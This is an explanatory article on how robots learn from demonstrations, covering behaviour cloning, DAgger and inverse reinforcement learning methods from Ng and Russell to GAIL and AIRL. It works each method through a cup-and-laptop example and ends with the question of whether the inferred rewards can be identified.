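# Learning reward functions from human demonstrations and narrated demonstrations in robots and vision-based agents

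## Teaching a robot by showing it: policies, rewards and demonstrations

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for programming robots in which a person performs a task and an algorithm turns the recording into behaviour. These methods are useful because many tasks are far easier to show than to specify. For example, most people can carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table, but hardly anyone could write a program that captures everything that makes one way of carrying it better than another. Some methods copy what the person did. Others try to infer what the person wanted, express it as a scoring rule, and have the robot look for behaviour with a high score. A scoring rule can apply in situations the person never showed, but its errors may go unnoticed until the robot acts on it.

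### A cup, a laptop and a person

Much of the research uses the same scene, in which a robot arm carries a cup across a table past a laptop. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), the arm has to stay close to the table, avoid passing above the laptop, or keep the cup upright. Later work combines these requirements and adds a person standing nearby.

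The *state* describes the scene at one moment. In *Masked IRL* (2025), it consists of 19 numbers: three for the position of the robot's gripper, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. An *action* is what the robot does next, typically a small change in the gripper's position and orientation. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. A *policy* is the rule the robot uses to choose its next action from what it observes. Robots that work from cameras observe images instead of these 19 numbers, which makes learning harder.

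A *reward function* scores states, actions or trajectories, and the robot tries to make the score as high as it can. Engineers often build it from *features*, which are measured aspects of the scene. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use four that matter for the cup: horizontal distance to the laptop, horizontal distance to the person, height above the table, and how upright the cup is. Each feature φ has a weight w, and the reward for a state s is the weighted sum

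R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + w₄φ₄(s).

The reward for a trajectory adds this up over all its states, of which there are 21 in the simulation. A positive weight on distance to the laptop favours staying away from it, and a negative weight on height favours keeping the cup low. The ratio of two weights sets a trade-off, such as how much closer to the laptop the arm may go to stay further from the person. The table in the simulation also holds an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. Their correct weight is zero, but the robot is not given this information at the start.

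### Three ways to demonstrate, and what each one misses

The teacher can take hold of the arm and move it through the task, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. The motors cancel out gravity so that the arm moves freely, and its joint sensors record where it goes. This needs no equipment beyond the robot itself, as *A Practical Roadmap to Learning from Demonstration for Robotic Manipulators in Manufacturing* (2024) notes. However, *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) explains that the robot's controller is off while the person moves the arm, so the data contain positions but no commands. The researchers recover the commands by resetting the scene and having the robot replay the motion. This works well for movement through free air but badly when the arm has to press on something, because a controller that is to push down on a soap pump must aim below the pump's surface,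 and the recorded position shows only the surface. The replay also supplies camera images without the teacher's hand in the way. Replaying becomes infeasible for long tasks, according to *KineDex* (2025). Suitable sensors can capture some of the missing information during the demonstration itself. *Towards Forceful Robotic Foundation Models* (2025) describes hand-guided demonstrations that record forces through the arm's joint torques or through touch sensors.

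In remote control, or teleoperation, the operator uses a joystick, a virtual-reality controller or a similar device. The system logs exactly the commands the robot received, and nobody's hand blocks the camera, but with ordinary devices the operator cannot feel what the gripper touches. The device also affects the motion. Li and colleagues treat the recorded actions as the person's own policy passed through a device-specific filter, and they note that joystick-style controllers make straight lines easy. In *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026), Vanc, Behrens and colleagues had eight people teach three tasks by hand-guiding, by joystick and by hand gestures tracked by a sensor. The joystick paths were segmented because users had to break each movement into separate shifts and turns. Wrapping a cable took 24 seconds on average by hand-guiding, 65 by joystick and 75 by gesture, and the robot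 succeeded 58%, 53% and 49% of the time when it replayed those recordings. When the task was only to pick up a peg, the joystick did best, at 99% against 88% for hand-guiding.

These figures measure replay rather than learning, but they also matter for reward inference. If the cup moves straight toward the person and then turns sharply away, the teacher may have preferred that path, or it may just have been easy to steer with the thumbstick. An algorithm that treats every trajectory as evidence of a preference cannot distinguish these explanations without a model of the device.

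The third option is to film a person doing the task with their own hands. This is the easiest method for the teacher but the hardest for the robot to learn from, because the video contains no robot commands, joint angles or contact forces. *ATG-MoE* (2026), which concerns industrial assembly, stresses that mapping the observed motion to robot actions is complex. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) adds that simple imitation from human video fails because humans and robots look and move differently.

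None of these recordings includes the teacher's reason for a movement. If the teacher moves the cup in a wide arc around the laptop, they may be protecting the laptop or may just need room for their elbow.

### Copying the actions

The simplest use of a demonstration is behaviour cloning, which involves no reward function. Each recorded moment becomes a training example that pairs a state with the teacher's action, and a neural network learns to predict the action from the state.

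The robot's own actions determine which states it meets next, so a small error can carry the cup a few centimetres off the demonstrated path, to a place where the teacher never was. The network has no examples there, so its next prediction is likely to be worse, and the cup drifts further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of these errors. Let the task last T steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the probability that the learner's action differs from the teacher's *in states that the teacher visits*. The learner's expected total cost then exceeds the teacher's by at most T²ε. The bound grows with T² because the learner can make an error at any of the T steps, and one error can raise the cost of all the steps that remain.

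With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 0.01 × 100² = 100, which is the largest total cost possible, since each step's cost is at most 1. The theorem therefore does not rule out that a robot that copies its teacher with 99% accuracy will fail at nearly everything. Actual problems need not be this bad. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction example by Kääriäinen with an exact formula for the expected number of mistakes. At this error rate and length, the formula gives about 29 mistakes, compared with one if errors did not lead to further errors.

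Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), collects the missing examples. The learner runs its current policy, the teacher labels each state it reaches with the action they would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the data gathered so far before repeating the cycle. The extra cost is roughly uTε, where ε is the error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the remaining task if the teacher takes over afterwards. With u equal to 1, the extra cost in the example falls from 100 to 0.01 × 100 = 1. But u can be as large as T, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than the old one. Drifting toward the laptop adds little cost because the teacher can steer back, but spilling coffee into the keyboard adds a lot because the teacher can't undo it.

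Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. Plain behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of expert driving, because the laps were similar and contained hardly any recoveries. With DAgger, the kart no longer fell off after 15 rounds. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them and so never showed how to get loose.

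*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces part of the quadratic penalty to how the learner measures its training error. If the learner minimises the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the teacher's action, the penalty can grow linearly with T rather than quadratically, even without corrections from the teacher. This result assumes that the teacher always acts the same way in the same state, that all time steps share one policy, and that the learner's class of policies includes the teacher's.

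Robot arms are a harder case because their actions are continuous, so a learner can approximate them but never match them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error in execution can then exceed the training error by a factor exponential in T, even if the teacher is smooth and consistent and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof relies on two physical systems that a learner cannot tell apart using only the demonstrations. A learner that copies the teacher's corrections well enough to match the data will destabilise one of them. The theorem also covers inverse reinforcement learning if the learner has no further interaction with its environment, so inferring a reward does not by itself avoid the problem.

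In simulations, it helps limit compounding error to predict several actions at once and carry them out as a block ("action chunking"), or to use a diffusion policy, a network that produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) finds that adding noise to the expert's actions during recording gives the learner enough examples of recovery without repeated queries to the teacher. Compounding error is therefore a weaker argument against copying demonstrations than it was in 2010.

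### Inferring the goal

The alternative is to infer a reward function that would make the demonstrated behaviour sensible, and then have the robot plan for that reward. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) trace this problem, now called inverse reinforcement learning, to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 posed the "inverse optimal control" problem and solved a simple case. In 1998 Stuart Russell formulated it for machine learning as finding the reward function an agent is optimising, given its behaviour over time, its sensory inputs and a model of its surroundings. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Andrew Ng and Russell (2000), gave the first methods for the standard mathematical setting of reinforcement learning. It also pointed out that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem that has occupied the field ever since. Maximum entropy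 inverse reinforcement learning, a probabilistic version, came later.

An explicit reward has several advantages. If someone moves the laptop, a copied motion may pass right over it, but a reward for distance from the laptop still applies. An arm with different joints cannot reuse the old commands, but it can use a reward based on the tilt of the cup. A cloned policy is trained to reproduce the teacher's motions, including any shakiness, whereas a planner can find a trajectory that scores higher than any of the teacher's. Someone can also inspect a reward with four weights and notice a near-zero weight on distance to the person before the robot moves. This last advantage shrinks when the reward is itself a large neural network. According to the McGill slides, the reward in planning tasks is often much more compact than the best policy.

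How much of this a method achieves depends on whether it has found the right reward, but early successes did not require that. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, measured by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Researchers later used inferred rewards for complex helicopter manoeuvres, as *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) illustrates. Matching the expert is enough to repeat the same manoeuvre, but it may not be enough when the laptop is moved or the arm is changed, because two rewards that favour the same behaviour in the demonstrated task can favour different behaviour in the new one.

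Much of robotics nevertheless starts from imitation for practical reasons. Turning a reward into actions requires either a planner with a good model of the scene or reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries things and keeps what scores well. Foster and colleagues note that imitation removes the need for such exploration, tends to require less data, and often trains much more stably. In 2025 Simchowitz and colleagues described imitation as the most popular way of training robots with machine learning. The large datasets behind this work come mostly from remote control. Li and colleagues found that hand-guided data gave better policies on two of their three tasks, the exception being the soap pump, but the people in their study preferred remote control for collecting data at scale because hand-guiding is tiring. In factory assembly, however, *ATG-MoE* reports that hand-guiding accounts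 for 41% of published methods.

### Adding words

A teacher can also give instructions or narrate. An *instruction* is a command or task label attached to a demonstration. It covers the whole task and may be written by someone other than the demonstrator. *Masked IRL* gives this example for the cup: "Stay close to the table surface. Carry the cup upright." *Narration* is what the demonstrator says aloud during the demonstration, such as "I'm going round this side so nothing drips on the laptop" as the arm makes its detour. It relates to a particular moment and may explain the reason for a movement, which the movement alone doesn't show, though real speech is also full of hesitations and unrelated remarks. Systems that learn from narrated demonstrations have to match the words to the movements.

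Language also leaves things unspecified. The example instruction does not mention the laptop or the person, perhaps because they do not matter for this task, or because the speaker thought it obvious that hot coffee should stay away from both.

The *intended reward* is the scoring that would express what the teacher wants, and the *inferred reward* is the scoring the robot ends up with. The central question about all these methods is when the two differ, and how badly. Merker and colleagues use one such case, in which a teacher carries the mug carefully but pays little attention to how close it comes to the person. As an invented example, suppose one path keeps the cup an average of 40 centimetres from the laptop and 20 from the person, while another keeps it 35 from the laptop and 60 from the person. If the intended reward gives both distances a weight of 0.5 per metre, the second path scores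 higher, by 0.475 to 0.30. If the robot has inferred the right weight for the laptop but a weight of zero for the person, the first path scores higher, by 0.20 to 0.175, and the robot carries the coffee within 20 centimetres of the person. With nobody at the table, only the distance to the laptop would count, and the first path would score higher under both rewards.

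## How inverse reinforcement learning computes a reward

A robot with recordings of a teacher's trips across the table still needs a procedure that turns them into weights. Researchers worked out the main procedures between 2000 and 2017, often to repair a particular fault in an earlier one. A small example is enough to compare most of them. Suppose the cup can travel by two paths. Path A runs straight past the laptop, with length 1.0 and laptop-closeness 1.0 in arbitrary units. Path B goes round, with length 1.2 and closeness 0.4. The reward is

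R = −w₁ × length − w₂ × closeness,

and in ten demonstrations the teacher takes B eight times and A twice.

### Rewards that make the teacher optimal

The first method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, from 2000, covers the easiest case. The task has a finite number of states, and the algorithm knows what the teacher would do in each of them and where every action leads. Number the actions so that the teacher's choice in every state is action 1. Let P₁ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the teacher's action, and Pₐ the same table for some other action a. Let R list the reward of each state, and let γ be the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 by which rewards shrink for each step of delay. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the condition that Ng and Russell proved. The teacher's behaviour is optimal exactly when

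(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state, the total discounted reward the teacher can expect from there on. Multiplying it by P₁ or Pₐ averages that value over the possible next states. So the condition requires that no other action lead to next states with a higher average value than the teacher's action does. The current state's reward cancels out because it is the same for every action, as Oh's lecture derivation in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows.

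These inequalities are linear in R, so a linear-programming solver can handle them efficiently. But many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell therefore maximized the gap between the teacher's action and the next best one, while capping the size of the rewards and penalizing the sum of their absolute values. The penalty pushes the reward of most states to zero. Nothing in the demonstrations supports this preference for large gaps and few rewarded states, and Ng and Russell call such rules heuristics.

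When the algorithm has only recordings of the teacher instead of the teacher's complete policy, it represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and keeps a list of policies. In each round, it finds the weights under which the teacher outscores the listed policies by the widest margin, uses reinforcement learning to compute the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the list.

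In the two-path example, B is optimal if 0.6w₂ is at least 0.2w₁. With w₁ = 1, w₂ must be at least one third. But the teacher also took A twice, and A is optimal only if w₂ is at most one third. Both choices are optimal only when w₂ is exactly one third, where the two paths tie. The teacher took B four times as often as A, but this solution doesn't reflect that preference because the optimality condition doesn't allow for occasional mistakes.

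### Matching the teacher's averages

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng set themselves an easier target than the true reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, a policy's expected total reward depends only on its *feature expectations*, the discounted total of each feature that it accumulates on average. Write μ for the robot's feature expectations and μ_E for the teacher's. For any weights w whose length as a vector is at most 1,

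|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖μ − μ_E‖.

If a robot's feature expectations are within ε of the teacher's, its total reward is also within ε of the teacher's, whatever weights the teacher gives the features.

The simpler of their two algorithms starts from an arbitrary policy and uses the difference between the teacher's feature expectations and the robot's as the first set of weights. Reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights. The algorithm then finds the point on the line between the old and new feature expectations that is nearest the teacher's. It uses the difference between the teacher's feature expectations and that point as the next set of weights, and repeats until the difference is small enough.

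In the two-path example, the algorithm needs one round. The teacher's averages are 1.16 for length and 0.52 for closeness. If the robot starts by always taking A, the differences are +0.16 and −0.48, so the first reward adds 0.16 per unit of length and subtracts 0.48 per unit of closeness. The best path under that reward is B. The teacher's averages lie exactly on the line between A and B, four fifths of the way to B, so the algorithm stops with a policy that takes B with probability 0.8. This policy does exactly as well as the teacher under any choice of weights. However, the reward that produced it favors longer paths, which is not what the teacher wanted. The robot also copies the teacher's mistakes and passes close to the laptop on one trip in five. To avoid that, Abbeel and Ng suggest that a designer look through the policies found along the way and pick a good one.

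They also proved how many demonstrations are enough. With four features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerated error of 1 when the largest possible total is 10, their formula gives about 4,060 demonstrations for 95% confidence. Their experiments needed far fewer. In a highway simulation, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that hit as many cars as possible. After 30 rounds, they chose a policy for each style by inspection, and each policy visibly reproduced its style. The policy learned from the collision style scored slightly higher on the collision feature than the human driver, at 0.133 against 0.117. Its weight on collisions was positive, while the weight learned from careful driving was negative, though the theory gives no guarantee about the weights.

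Each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, which is quick on a small simulated highway but slow on a real robot arm. The method also depends on good features. Abbeel and Ng showed that the learned policy's shortfall relative to the expert grows at most in proportion to the part of the reward that the features miss, so the guarantee is weak when they miss most of it. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) tested a later version of feature matching on a simulated walking robot called Ant, and the resulting policies did consistently worse than random actions.

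### A probability for every reward

Statistics offers a way to tolerate mistakes. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treated the demonstrations as evidence about the reward. The calculation starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward and applies Bayes' rule:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R) × P(R).

The first factor on the right requires a model of how people err. The usual assumption, called the noisily rational model, is that the teacher chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward). The teacher chooses at random when the rationality parameter β is 0 and almost always takes the best option when β is large. In tasks with many steps, the exponent uses the value of each action in place of reward, where value is the immediate reward plus the rewards that can follow.

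Suppose that β = 1, w₁ stays at 1, and w₂ is initially equally likely to be 0, 2 or 4. Under the model, the teacher then chooses path B with probability 0.45, 0.73 or 0.90, respectively. After eight trips by path B and two by path A, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 5% to w₂ = 0, 55% to w₂ = 2 and 40% to w₂ = 4. Ten demonstrations are enough to show that the teacher cares about the laptop, but hardly enough to determine how much. After a hundred trips in the same proportion, the probability that w₂ = 2 would be about 96%.

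The output is therefore a distribution over rewards, which keeps information that a single best guess discards. A robot can use the distribution to tell when it needs another demonstration. Finding the distribution takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to plan for each candidate reward it considers. It needs the plan to work out how probable the teacher's actions are under that reward. According to *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a plain implementation may solve this planning problem thousands of times. The algorithm can do this without running the robot, but it needs a model of what the robot's actions will do.

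### The maximum entropy likelihood

In 2008, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues combined feature matching with a probabilistic model of the teacher in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Feature matching alone is ambiguous because, with more than a few paths, many mixtures of paths have the same feature averages. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most spread-out mixture that has those averages. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the result as the most non-committal reward consistent with the demonstrations.

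The derivation takes a few lines. Let f(τ) be the feature totals of trajectory τ, and f̄ their average over the demonstrations. The task is to choose probabilities p(τ) that maximise the entropy −Σ p(τ) ln p(τ), subject to Σ p(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ p(τ) = 1. Attach a multiplier w to the first constraint and λ to the second, as is usual in constrained optimisation. Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives

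−ln p(τ) − 1 + w·f(τ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

p(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(w·f(τ)) over all trajectories.

The multipliers w are the reward weights. The formula is the noisily rational model applied to whole trajectories, with β = 1. Any other fixed β would only rescale the weights.

To fit the weights, maximise the average log probability of the demonstrations:

L(w) = w·f̄ − ln Z(w).

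The derivative of ln Z is (1/Z) Σ f(τ) exp(w·f(τ)), which equals Σ p(τ) f(τ), the feature average under the model. The gradient is then

∇L = f̄ − Σ p(τ) f(τ),

the demonstrated feature average minus the one the model expects. L has no false peaks when the reward is a weighted sum, so following the gradient uphill leads to the best fit. At the top the two averages agree, as the constraint demanded at the outset.

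In the two-path example, the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The rewards are −1.0 for A and −1.2 for B, and their exponentials, 0.368 and 0.301, sum to Z = 0.669. The model's probability is therefore 0.301/0.669 = 0.45 for B and 0.55 for A. Its average closeness is 0.55 × 1.0 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.73, compared with 0.52 for the teacher. Closeness enters the reward with a minus sign, so the gradient for w₂ is 0.73 − 0.52 = +0.21, and w₂ rises.

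| w₂ | Probability of B | Expected closeness | Gradient for w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.73 | +0.21 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.56 | +0.04 |
| 2.64 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

We can also solve for w₂ directly. For B to have a probability of 0.8, its reward must exceed A's by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386. The difference between the rewards is 0.6w₂ − 0.2, so w₂ = 1.586/0.6, or about 2.64. This calculation fixes w₁ at 1. If w₁ could also vary, other pairs of weights would fit just as well.

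A robot that maximises the fitted reward takes B every time, because the model treats the two trips by A as noise. If the teacher had taken B on all ten trips, no finite w₂ would have matched the demonstrations, because any finite weight gives B a probability below 1. In practice, a penalty on large weights keeps w₂ finite.

The formula for p(τ) assumes that the same action always has the same result. When results are partly random, weighting whole trajectories by their exponentiated reward would treat lucky outcomes as if the teacher had chosen them. Ziebart's 2010 *causal* version instead applies the exponential rule to each action, using only what has happened so far. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of inverse reinforcement learning.

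### Why the normalising sum is hard

With two paths, Z has two terms. In the simulation described earlier, a trajectory of the cup has 21 states and therefore 20 moves. Even if the gripper could only step up, down, left, right, forward or back, Z would have 6²⁰ terms, one for each of about 3.7 million billion trajectories. Every change in the weights changes Z, so the fitting procedure has to recompute it at each step.

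Dynamic programming avoids listing the trajectories by working backwards from the last move and storing, for each position, the sum over all possible continuations. If the space above the table is a grid of 50 × 50 × 50 cells, that takes about 15 million small calculations, which a computer does almost at once. But the cup's orientation also matters, and adding three angles at the same resolution increases the number of cells from 125,000 to more than 15 billion. The method also requires knowing in advance where every action leads, and nobody has an exact model of how coffee moves in a tilting cup. Predicting taxi drivers' behaviour was a manageable problem for Ziebart and colleagues, but the exact calculation is far from feasible for a robot arm with continuous joint angles and motor torques.

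### Neural networks and sampled trajectories

The features were the other bottleneck. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot arm that had to hold a cup upright and avoid moving it above electronics. The reward for this one task used about 95 yes-or-no features, including histograms of distances to objects, the gripper's orientation, and whether an object was electronic.

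A neural network can replace the weighted sum, as in an early example, *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The gradient has the same form, except that the derivative of the network's output replaces the features. Training therefore raises the reward of the demonstrated trajectories and lowers it for the trajectories the model expects. Computing the expectation still requires Z, however, and these early tests used small problems where exact planning was feasible.

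*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimated Z by importance sampling, using trajectories that the robot carried out itself. If a sampling rule produces trajectory τ with probability q(τ), the average of exp(R(τ))/q(τ) over the samples is an estimate of Z. Dividing by q corrects for how often the rule produces each trajectory.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sampling rule q. At the fitted weights, the exponentiated rewards of A and B are 0.026 and 0.105, and their sum, Z, is 0.131. If q picks A with probability 0.9, there is a 35% chance that ten samples will include no B, and the estimate is then 0.026/0.9 = 0.029, less than a quarter of the true value. If q picks A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, as the model does, a single sample gives the exact answer, because 0.026/0.2 and 0.105/0.8 both equal 0.131. The ideal sampling rule is therefore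 the noisily rational policy for the reward that the algorithm is learning.

Guided cost learning approaches this ideal by alternating between updating the reward and improving the controller. The robot runs its current controller a few times and adds the results to a pool of samples. The algorithm adjusts the reward network using the whole pool, then improves the controller for the new reward, limiting how much the controller can change in each update. When training uses small batches, the samples used to estimate Z must also include demonstrations. Otherwise, training can raise the reward of the demonstrations without limit, because the estimate of Z does not rise to offset it.

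A network with thousands of parameters can fit 30 demonstrations in many ways, so Finn and colleagues added two penalties. One discourages abrupt changes in the reward along a trajectory. The other favors rewards that increase throughout each demonstration, because they assumed that a teacher makes steady progress toward a goal. They acknowledge that this assumption does not always hold perfectly.

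The researchers tested the method on a PR2, a two-armed research robot, using 25 to 30 hand-guided demonstrations per task. Learning to place a plate in a dish rack took about 90 trial runs, after which the robot succeeded every time. An earlier method with a fixed sampler never succeeded. A hand-written reward made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

The harder task was to pour almonds into a cup that the robot had to locate by camera. The controller trained alongside the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time. But when the researchers used the finished reward to train a new controller for new cup positions, the success rate fell to 34%. The learned reward described good behaviour near the trajectories in the pool but was unreliable elsewhere. Finn and colleagues conclude that one can still learn such tasks "by retaining the learned policy, and discarding the cost function"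 (a cost is a reward with its sign reversed). Having to discard the reward is a weakness in a method meant to infer one. They also tried to learn rewards directly from image pixels, without success.

### A discriminator as a temporary reward

Ho and Ermon argued in 2016 that searching for a reward may be unnecessary when only the policy is needed. Their theorem covers maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning with no restriction on the reward function. Running reinforcement learning on the resulting reward produces a policy that visits each state and takes each action exactly as often as the teacher does. The reward serves only as a set of multipliers that enforce this match, as the weights did in the derivation above.

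Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) uses a classifier to make the learner's behaviour match the teacher's. This *discriminator* is a neural network D that takes a state and an action as input and estimates the probability that they came from the learner rather than the teacher. The learner treats log D as a cost, so it moves toward behaviour that D classifies as the teacher's. In each round of training, the learner collects new trajectories, D is trained to distinguish them from the demonstrations, and the learner's policy network is updated slightly to reduce the cost.

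In the two-path example, a perfectly trained discriminator's output D for each path is the learner's probability of taking it divided by the sum of the learner's and teacher's probabilities. Suppose the learner takes B 45% of the time and the teacher 80%. Then D is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.80) = 0.36 for B and 0.55/(0.55 + 0.20) = 0.73 for A. A lower D means a higher reward, so the learner shifts toward B. If it overshoots and takes B 90% of the time, D is 0.53 for B and 0.33 for A, and A now has the higher reward. The reward changes even though the teacher's preferences don't, because the discriminator corrects the learner's current behavior.

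Once the learner matches the teacher, D is 0.80/(0.80 + 0.80) = 0.5 for B and 0.20/(0.20 + 0.20) = 0.5 for A. The discriminator now scores both paths equally, so a new robot trained on it would not learn to prefer either. The training data do not determine D for a path that neither the teacher nor the learner took. A discriminator saved from earlier in training is no better as a reward, because its output depends on what the learner was doing at the time. With camera images, the discriminator may also tell the teacher from the learner by details unrelated to the task.

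GAIL therefore outputs a policy. It needs few demonstrations, and in simulation it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. On a simulated humanoid it matched the expert with every dataset size tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60%. Cloning did better on a simple reaching task. But GAIL needs many trial runs, about as many as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward, according to Ho and Ermon. All nine of their tasks were simulated, and on a physical arm that much trial and error would be slow and hard on the equipment.

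### Getting a reusable reward out of the discriminator

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the contest between learner and discriminator but changed the discriminator's internal form. In their method, AIRL, the discriminator estimates the probability that a sample came from the teacher, and it must have the shape

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

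where π is the probability that the learner's own policy gives to the action, and f is the only part that training can adjust. When learner and teacher match, D is again 0.5 everywhere. But that now requires exp(f) = π, so f = ln π, which is not flat. For the two paths, f is ln 0.8 for B and ln 0.2 for A. The difference is 1.386, exactly the gap between the two rewards in the maximum entropy fit.

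This f can serve as a reward, but it is fragile because it scores each action by how good that action was in the training environment. If the best route there began with a move to the left, f gives that move the highest score, even after someone blocks that side of the table.

Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s is the current state and s′ the next one. The terms in h are a kind of bonus that Ng, Harada and Russell had studied in 1999. Added up along a trajectory, the bonuses for the states in between cancel, so they cannot change which policy is best. The hope is that h absorbs everything specific to the training environment and leaves in g what the teacher values. Fu and colleagues proved that this works, up to an added constant, if actions have predictable results, the true reward depends only on the state, and the states connect in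 a suitable way. Distance to the laptop meets the second condition. A preference for gentle movements does not, because it concerns actions.

AIRL outputs a policy and a reward. It performed about as well as GAIL when the task stayed the same and far better when the environment changed after training. But the demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward, so the experiments did not test AIRL on human demonstrations, whose inconsistencies are harder to handle. Like GAIL, AIRL requires the agent to practice the task repeatedly during training.

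### What is still in use

The maximum entropy likelihood has outlasted the systems of 2016 and 2017. *Masked IRL*, from 2025, trains its reward on the same objective, with the same noisily rational teacher, and estimates the normalising term by importance sampling. Its reward is a neural network that takes a written instruction as a second input, so one network can serve many preferences. Hand-made features are also still in use, for example in 2026 work by Merker and colleagues. Bayesian methods are still being developed too, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* aims to reduce the planning they require.

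Researchers have largely stopped trying to recover the exact reward. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) states that this is not possible and measures success in weaker ways, such as whether the inferred reward leads to the same best action. In its setting, the person being observed is still learning the task. If the observer knows only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks toward zero, no algorithm is guaranteed to learn more than which action is best. If the person follows the noisily rational rule with a known β, and their own estimates of the reward converge, the observer can learn how much better each action is than the others. Likewise, in the two-path example, the eight trips by B suggest only that w₂ is above one third. The figure of 2.64 comes from combining those trips with the teacher's two lapses and an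 assumed rule for how people make mistakes.

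## Why the same demonstrations fit many rewards

The fitted weights in the two-path example, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2.64, depended on fixing w₁ at 1. If both weights can vary, the demonstrations require only that the reward of path B, round the laptop, exceed that of path A by 1.386:

−0.2w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 1.386.

One equation cannot fix two unknowns, so every pair of weights on this line fits the demonstrations equally well. One such pair is w₁ = −6.93 and w₂ = 0, which describes a person who enjoys long trips and doesn't care about the laptop. Every pair on the line predicts that the teacher takes B 80% of the time, so more trips across the same table would not tell them apart. The weights are therefore not *identifiable*, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one value for each.

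Now suppose someone moves the laptop, so that the short path stays away from it (length 1.0, closeness 0.4) and the long path runs past it (length 1.2, closeness 1.0).

| Weights | Reward of short path | Reward of long path | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2.64 | −2.06 | −3.84 | short path |
| w₁ = −6.93, w₂ = 0 | 6.93 | 8.32 | long path |

With the second pair, the robot carries coffee past the laptop even though its reward fits the demonstrations perfectly. But most weight pairs on the line are safe, because the short path scores highest in the new scene whenever w₁ is above −3.47. The robot can therefore get the weights badly wrong and still behave correctly. Ambiguity is harmless as long as all the rewards that fit the demonstrations lead to the same best behaviour wherever the robot will work.

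### Changes to a reward that leave behaviour alone

A reward of zero everywhere fits any perfect teacher's demonstrations. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this example makes the problem look worse than it is. If the reward is zero, the noisily rational model predicts an even split between A and B, so the teacher's choice of the same option on eight trips in ten is evidence against a zero reward.

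Potential shaping, the kind of bonus that AIRL builds into its discriminator, is harder to rule out. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added terms are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential except Φ(s₀) is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is −Φ(s₀). (If the task ends, the final state must have a potential of zero.) This changes the return of every trajectory from the same start by the same amount, so the best one stays the best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proved that no other added term is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy without further assumptions about the environment.

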